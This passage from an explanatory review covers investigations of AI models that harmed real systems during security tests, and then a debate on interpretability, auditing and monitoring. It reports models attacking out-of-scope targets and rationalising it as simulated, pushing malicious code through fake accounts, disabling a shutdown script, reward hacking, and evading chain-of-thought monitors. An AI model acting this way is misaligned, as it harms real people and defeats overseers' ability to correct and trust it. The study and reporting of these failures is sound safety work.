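The researchers started with the chain of thought. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

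The researchers tested whether the evidence supported that conclusion by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion in only 1% of cases. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when it was actively trying to work out whether the internet was real.

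Part of the gap may be legitimate. The fresh copies saw the results but not the earlier context, which included the false statement about internet access, and the researchers asked them directly whether each result looked real. A model that has read that statement has some reason to treat a realistic website as fake.

The researchers also paused the transcripts at many points and questioned the models. Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, even though more evidence had accumulated that the systems were real. When the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked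 why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It said the company was real in 89% of answers, but claimed to have permission to access the company's system in 75%. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

Anthropic trusts models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the July diagnosis was wrong because it took the models' written reasoning at face value. The same reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. With the research model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written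 about the harm it was causing.

### Rerunning the model with edited evidence

Resampling doesn't depend on a model's account of itself. It is similar to activation patching, except that the researcher changes the text the model reads instead of its activations:

1. Cut the transcript shortly before a harmful decision.
2. Change one piece of evidence, for instance by adding signs that a website is real.
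3. Let the model continue many times, with another model imitating the websites and tools if the test covers several steps.
4. Compare how often it takes the harmful action with and without the change.

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought that nothing was real, evidence against this belief should have made it attack less often. The researchers tested this at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package:

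| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
| --- | --- |
| Signs that the target was real | Mentioned this possibility in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, as before |
| A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |

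The first result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. It shows that raising the possibility of real harm was not enough to make the model stop. It doesn't prove that Mythos 5 knew the system was real, because a model can mention that possibility and still consider it unlikely.

In another test, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity outweighs earlier instructions, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents.

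Resampling also weakened the most encouraging evidence from July. When the researchers reran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Suppose each further block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping. The chance that it would stop within 100 actions would then be

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

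If its decisions depend strongly on one another, however, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The researchers changed the research model's instructions to offer a command for ending a task that had become impossible, with no penalty for using it. The model then always gave up within four turns of losing its original target. Its persistence therefore depended partly on having no acceptable way to stop.

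Evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, as the researchers expected, because its output already described the company as real. The model took some action against the company in about 69% of runs with the original transcript and 67% after the researchers added a registration record for an established business. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and almost all of the remaining actions only read data. A firmer instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

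These results distinguish two failures that produce similar behaviour. Training a model to recognise real systems would do little to correct Opus 4.7, which needed to check whether it had permission. However, the reruns start from transcripts in which the model has already misbehaved, so they may overstate how likely it is to misbehave in a fresh run.

### What the activations added

The researchers also looked for signs that the models' internal states differed from their statements. One tool was the *template lens*, or T-lens, which measures how similar an activation is to the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text. For example, if an activation is close to the average for "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even if it doesn't write the word.

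The sentences in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated contained no hedging words such as "probably" and "perhaps", but the T-lens detected such words at 11.6% of token positions in them, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

The second tool was the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in its reasoning for 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, although this possibility did not appear in the nearby text.

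These descriptions are hard to interpret. In one, a "real" payment page had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. The tool also invents details, so its error rate matters. Running it on transcripts from simulated environments would show how often it still describes things as real.

The researchers then applied the autoencoder to answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. They counted an answer as rationalisation only if at least three of five sets of descriptions each contained at least ten tokens with signs of it, and 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) qualified. Some descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument that its actions were safe, so the autoencoder may simply have described the text.

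The research model gave a somewhat clearer result. The researchers asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. It answered no 225 times but continued the task anyway in 210 of those answers, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it did. Ten of those 210 showed stable signs of rationalisation. The researchers found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison makes it less likely that the tool detects rationalisation indiscriminately, but it relies on only ten positive cases.

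Anthropic concludes that the activation evidence only "weakly" suggests a gap between what Mythos 5 said and its internal state. Neither tool changes the model's activations, so neither could show whether an unspoken doubt affected its actions. The evidence about causes came mainly from editing transcripts, and the assessment does not trace the decisions to particular neurons or features.

### Reproducing the failure in a simulation

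A few transcripts can't show how common a fault is, so the researchers built simulated security exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. They counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

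Each time one of these three models caused severe harm, its reasoning described at least part of the situation as fake. The models were right in this case, so the results are hard to apply to real systems. An automated auditor also tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test.

A second simulation used ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by testing or crossing the boundary of its environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models across all the simulations, but its chart for this simulation shows a rate of 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

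### Searching the training for a root cause

The researchers then looked for the source of the biased reasoning. They ran each model five times on each of 12 scenarios, and a grader model scored the bias in each run from 1 to 10, where 1 was best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

The older models Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 had higher average bias scores than Mythos 5 but caused severe harm in only 21% to 39% of the simulated security exercises. Biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, therefore can't fully explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse.

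Next, the researchers examined Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Automated classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of early attempts and 2.0% of late ones. In the most common form, the model argued that a test would not detect a broken rule.

The behavior most like the incident was much rarer. In about 0.025% of attempts, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. Most of these cases came from faulty computer tasks that lacked their intended solution. The model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that training on so many simulations may make models assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

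This behaviour became less common, whereas rewarding it in training should have made it more common. It was still more frequent in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models. The classifiers could detect only excuses that the model wrote out, so the search might have missed others.

The best evidence came from training two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without a set of tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. On these tasks, Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without them because employees found it more usable and the tasks seemed to make the model lazy, but it now considers that decision a mistake.

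In a later experiment, the researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider range of such tasks. Its average bias score fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The lack of these tasks probably made the fault worse, but the experiment doesn't show what first caused it.

Anthropic also tested a suspected cause by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without properly doing the task. It then ran the model in a simplified simulation of the July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. The model completed the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released Claude models, including Mythos 5, ever completed it. Reward hacking can therefore lead to serious attacks, but the experiment did not reproduce the fault in Mythos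 5 that the researchers were trying to explain.

Anthropic found no definitive root cause, which fits Rosser and Lee's finding that many behaviours are hard to trace to particular training examples. Not knowing the cause limits what a developer can repair. The extra training tasks address this fault, but nobody can say which related faults they leave in place.

### The UK incident and outside checks

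A separate incident let another team test much of this diagnosis. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, detected unusual data leaving its security tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

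Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, so the misconfiguration that started the earlier incidents can't have caused these.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the attack for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces earlier text with a summary. The original summaries described real people as "personas", which could pass a false conclusion on to the next part of the run. The researchers replaced such wording with neutral descriptions, then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was real and had nothing to do with the test.

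After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack or prepared for further attacks in all 25 simulated runs. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs.

This supports Anthropic's finding that evidence can change what Mythos 5 says without changing what it does. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often behaved the same way. But the result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between words and actions.

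Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that the developer was simulated. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the developer's project, although many human programmers use such files. All the invalid arguments they found favoured continuing the attack, which they interpret as motivated reasoning. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer really was human, so a model arguing that the developer was human had valid evidence to use.

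Mythos 5 was also the worst model in AISI's broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, where it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic's rates for these newer models are much higher, at about 30%, but they cover a wider range of harmful actions and come from a different set of simulations, so neither set of figures is a general rate of misbehaviour.

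Anthropic and AISI also explain the improvement differently, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out. Anthropic credits better training. AISI notes that the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore be better aligned, better at recognising tests, or both. AISI relied on the models' reasoning, answers and behaviour, and had no detailed information about how the companies trained them.

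Anthropic and AISI have agreed to share their transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents. On 20 October it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but the review relied only on Anthropic's August risk report.

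METR investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, classed 7% of the transcripts it examined as spoofed. Researchers therefore need to check that a transcript is a true record of the run before they rerun a model from it.

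## Whether finding and fixing faults this way can make models safe

Anthropic's investigators learned more about Mythos 5 by editing its transcripts than by reading its activations, but they still found no definitive root cause. Interpretability researchers disagree about how to proceed with such limited tools. Some still want to understand networks completely, while others now use whatever method they need to answer a particular safety question. Critics doubt that either approach will make powerful models safe.

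### The case for understanding everything

In 2025, Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of complete understanding with a comparison to debugging. Gao likens testing a model from outside to adding print statements to a program. Each experiment gives a little information, and the programmer may build a badly wrong picture from it. Programmers who switch to a real debugger discover many false assumptions at once, including some they didn't know they had made. Looking inside a model should matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, an honest model may act just like one that is *scheming*, which means behaving well only until it can safely pursue other goals.

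Gao also argues that understanding stays useful longer than a fix does. Programmers sometimes change settings until an error disappears, but the error can return at any time because nobody knows why the change helped. Future AI systems will probably differ a good deal from current ones, and a developer who understands why a safety method works is more likely to notice when a new design will break it.

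Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, and measures progress by how simple the circuits become and how strict a test they pass. The indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. In the weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity. The comparison favours the newer work, because OpenAI trained those models to be simple, while Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 as it was. On the strictest tests Gao can think of, every existing method scores zero. Gao considers an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1 a reachable milestone, but GPT-1 dates from 2018, so the programme is still a long way from current systems.

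Cammarata is more hopeful because, if a network's own neurons are readable, researchers can study large models directly and have AI agents run many experiments on them. The idea has attracted commercial interest. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

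### Google DeepMind's turn to concrete problems

DeepMind's interpretability team explains its change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then looks for a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models where success would count as progress on that problem. It first tries the methods that take the least effort, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering. In exploratory work, the team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising.

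In one of the team's case studies, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of mathematics problems in a computer terminal and told it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions said "please let us shut you down". The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although its behavior looked like self-preservation. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations. The result supports their explanation, but a model with a weak preference for staying on might also obey a firm order.

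The programme still includes work on a model's internals. In a project the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue. The cue appeared in every training example, so filtering the data could not remove it. After several ideas failed, they tried suppressing, during training, the activations that represented the unwanted concept. This can also prevent emergent misalignment.

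Nanda and colleagues abandoned complete reverse engineering as their goal for several reasons. Learned features leave errors that show no sign of going away, self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret, and agents that sample text and call tools over many turns are far more complicated than a single prediction. They still call reverse engineering "one bet among several" and don't want it to stop. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full-time, and lists the DeepMind post among its critiques.

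Some researchers think this standard will discourage the most valuable work. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory of evolution before those theories existed, especially if they considered only plans expected to work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that interpretability methods have drawbacks that prompting doesn't, but are judged by the same scores. Research then survives if it raises a score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

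DeepMind's standard is broader than these critics suggest, because a proxy task can test understanding itself. The task might be to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving, or to predict what an intervention will do. The historical argument is also hard to use as a guide, since most theories with no foreseeable use never became useful. But two weeks is very little time for a project like Gao's, which may not help with any current model for years.

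### Anthropic's 2027 target

The most definite promise came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) set the company a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In the longer term, he hopes for a "brain scan" that checks a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, correct what they found through training, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment.

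Amodei wants such a scan mainly because a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about the model. Testing for deceit from outside is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

The 2027 goal was more ambitious than Amodei's forecast. He said he would bet strongly that a reliable scan would exist within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. For interpretability to be ready in time, it had to advance faster than he expected.

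As of December 2026, the published evidence falls well short of showing that this approach can make models safe. Interpretability has contributed to real audits, including the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues helped with before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, but it produced only weak evidence about Mythos 5. Nobody knows what share of a model's problems any tool detects, because nobody has a complete list of those problems.

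The cybersecurity incidents also show that detecting a kind of fault doesn't prevent the harm it causes without an effective way to fix it. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task, and noted that it had already described both in earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. Lindsey writes that it used to work mainly towards breaking models down into understandable parts and explaining how the parts interact. It now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially finding the causes of bad behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express in words. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

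This brings Anthropic's position closer to DeepMind's, but for a partly different reason. DeepMind's researchers were disappointed by complicated methods and impressed by how much they could learn from models' written reasoning. Lindsey expects this reasoning to become less informative, which would make developers more dependent on reading activations.

### The sceptics

In September 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had just published a long critique of interpretability, debated Lucius Bushnaq, then an interpretability researcher at Apollo. The transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, contains some of the most basic objections. Segerie argued that deception could be so diffuse that no part of a model is deceptive, and that listing every feature in the hope of finding it is a poorly defined task. Segerie also said that if DeepMind announced that day that it had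 caught a deceptive model, it would not have done so by interpretability alone. Segerie became slightly less pessimistic after reading *Towards Monosemanticity*, but that prediction has held up fairly well. The investigation of Mythos 5, for example, relied mostly on the model's transcripts.

Segerie also doubted that developers should try to repair a system they understand so poorly. A software engineer who finds a bug in an unfamiliar module can patch code they only half understand, or work out what the module should do and rewrite it. Segerie thought rewriting would be easier for something as opaque as GPT-4, with language models helping to write the new program.

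Bushnaq agreed that most published interpretability was very bad, but blamed the choice of parts to study. Someone who recorded the transistors in a laptop's processor would learn little by looking for "the Apple transistor". They would first need to translate transistor states into program code. Bushnaq expects that a similar translation exists for networks, and that the result will be simpler than the weights but exactly equivalent to them.

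The argument for this comes from learning theory. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, one for each parameter of GPT-3, could fit its training text but would fail on anything new, because it would amount to a lookup table. GPT-3 does handle new text, so Bushnaq thought it must contain an algorithm much shorter than its list of weights. Segerie replied that some abilities may have no short description, and gave the example of expert chess players, who memorise many endgames. Bushnaq accepted this but thought memorised facts would be easy to separate out, like files on a disk.

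Even if Bushnaq is right, a description much shorter than the weights could be far too long to read. A description a thousandth as long as GPT-3's weights would contain 175 million numbers. Such a description would also help only if people could understand its parts separately, which the theory doesn't guarantee. The 2026 work on readable neurons supports Bushnaq's hope that networks have understandable parts, but it contradicts the claim that neurons are the wrong parts.

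### How complete an explanation has to be

A critic of Gao's argument asks what full understanding would mean. If one person must be able to answer any question about a model, the goal is unattainable, because a large model contains more detail than a person can keep in mind. Looking up details for each question would not solve this, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer, which requires knowing the whole model. If a well-supported approximate answer is enough, the ambitious programme starts to look like the pragmatic one.

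This is a strong objection to the goal, but less so to the research. Gao doesn't have a precise definition of full understanding and doesn't think the field needs one yet, since better circuits are an improvement however far the work gets. Engineers also rely on large programs that no single person fully understands, but they can do this because the parts interact in limited, documented ways. Researchers haven't established that this is true of language models.

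A model may also have no single explanation to complete, because it could use a different understandable mechanism for each narrow kind of prompt. Rai and colleagues found signs of this when their circuits failed on variants of the same task. A developer could still use a collection of narrow explanations to debug individual failures. To claim that the whole model was safe, they would also need to know that the collection covered every prompt that mattered.

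The pragmatic side has the better record so far, because most of the interpretability results that developers have used rest on very partial explanations. Gao's side would gain most if a complete explanation of a small model predicted a serious failure that probes, steering and prompting had all missed.

### Whether a clean audit can show that no faults remain

Testing alone gives weak assurance about rare faults. If a model behaves well in all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that limit is about 0.03%, or up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which would not hold if a scheming model recognised the tests.

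Interpretability could in principle do better by finding the mechanism before it causes a failure. How much a clean result is worth depends on how often the audit finds a fault that exists. Let p be the probability of a serious fault before the audit and d the chance that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

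Suppose p is 20%:

| Chance that the audit detects an existing fault | Probability of a fault after a clean result |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 18% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

Repeating the audit adds little if it misses the fault for the same reason each time. A larger problem is that nobody knows d for natural faults. Researchers can estimate it by planting faults, but Szablewski and colleagues found that the estimates vary greatly with the planting method.

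Bushnaq wants to know that a certain kind of training cannot produce a model that evades the detector, which is a stronger assurance than a high detection rate. Nanda has given up on this. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarises Nanda's view as that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The reason, according to quotations in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, is that models are too messy for anyone to understand enough of them to offer robust guarantees.

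Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests can offer guarantees either. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda's 2025 reply to arguments like Amodei's, recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. The combined protection depends on the safeguards failing in different cases. Three methods that each miss 30% of faults would together miss 2.7% if their misses were independent, but 30% if they all missed the same faults.

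Developers could measure Amodei's target more directly by publishing a sealed list of suspected faults before each release and later counting how many of the serious problems that emerged were on it. A high share over several releases would be much better evidence than success with planted faults, though the count would still leave out faults that nobody had discovered.

### What the model was supposed to do

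Debugging requires a standard of correct behaviour, which can easily be missing. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini's instructions contradicted each other, so the researchers fixed the problem by correcting the instructions, without changing the model. Similarly, Anthropic hadn't told the models in its security tests which systems were off limits.

For well-studied faults, developers can use sets of tests in place of a specification. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave each of their ten faults a short definition and several tests. Deception, for instance, meant stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false. When their AI agents trained a model to improve on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. A single test described the fault too narrowly, and a combination of different tests did better.

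But even several tests can all miss the same problem. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases and miss strategic deception entirely.

Tracing a mechanism doesn't show whether it is a fault. For example, a model needs to represent deception to write a detective story or recognise a scam. To find out how serious this problem is, researchers could give several groups of reviewers the developer's written rules and traces of new, ambiguous behaviour. If the groups usually agreed on which mechanisms were faulty, the rules would be a workable specification, but if they often disagreed, better tracing tools would not help much.

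### Whether AI can do the work

Tracing one answer by hand takes hours, so a thorough search of a large model needs automation. The experiment with AI agents suggests that the amount of human labour available may soon matter much less, at least for repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and for all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

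An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200, not counting the processors used for training. According to the study, the comparison was uneven because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

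The agents succeeded at a task with an automatic score. Interpretability work often has no such score, so a convincing but false label for a neuron may go unnoticed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite a warning by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous when flawed human judgment is the only check on their mistakes. If only an AI system understands how a model works, the developers also have to trust that system's report. This conflicts with the ambitious programme's aim, because they wanted interpretability to solve this kind of problem.

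Predictions partly solve this problem, because a person can check whether an intervention had the predicted effect without following the whole analysis. If AI agents regularly made correct, surprising predictions about large models, the objection about cost would be considerably weaker. But those predictions would not show that the agents had reported everything they found.

### Computation that the tools would miss

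Researchers develop and test their tools on current models, whose faults are often visible in behaviour. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. In the worst case, a model might encrypt its reasoning, so that every test and every reading of its output looked normal.

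Reading a model's chain of thought, the easiest way to monitor it, has become less trustworthy, partly because of developers' mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes errors that let the training signal depend on the chains of thought of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One of these errors went unnoticed for a long time. Such training can teach a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning without changing how it acts. The errors therefore make such reasoning weaker evidence that a model is safe, though they don't prove that the models learned to hide anything.

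Switching to monitoring activations helps only while developers avoid training against the monitor. If they penalise whatever a probe detects, the model may lose the fault or may learn to represent it in a form the probe misses. Bhalla and colleagues suspected something similar when training made their models less responsive to a refusal vector.

Researchers can test this by deliberately training a model to keep a fault while evading one tool, then checking whether tools not used in the training still find it. If they do, that would support Lindsey's hope of monitoring thoughts a model doesn't express. If the model evaded those tools too, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. Gao responds that a real understanding of the mechanism should be harder to evade than a detector that only correlates with that mechanism. That is plausible, but current tools explain too little of a large model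 to test it.

### Whether cheaper methods do as well

DeepMind's favourite evidence for simple methods comes from Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware that it was being tested. This raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to about 8%. Nanda also cites DeepMind's own experiments, in which simple probes outperformed sparse autoencoders.

Steering Sonnet 4.5 was simple, but the result was hard to interpret. According to Nanda and colleagues, several other steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. The 8% therefore depends on the choice of vector and does not cleanly measure how the model would behave outside a test. Lindsey's team settled on an interpretation only after much open-ended exploration, and Lindsey is wary of optimising for a task score during such work. A researcher who kept adjusting the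 vector until misbehaviour appeared could create the misbehaviour they were looking for.

Reading the chain of thought has an equally mixed record. It led DeepMind to a good explanation of Gemini's behaviour, but it misled Anthropic in July 2026, when the company accepted Mythos 5's written belief that its targets were simulated. In both cases, rerunning the model with altered text gave better evidence than the reasoning alone. This technique needs no access to activations and is the main alternative to tracing for investigating real incidents.

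Zeller's programmer also found the sorting bug with a single print statement. A full debugger is worth the effort when print statements fail. In language models, the equivalent would be faults that leave no trace in the text and don't respond to changes in it. Researchers have found few convincing examples in deployed models, perhaps because such faults are rare or current methods are bad at finding them.
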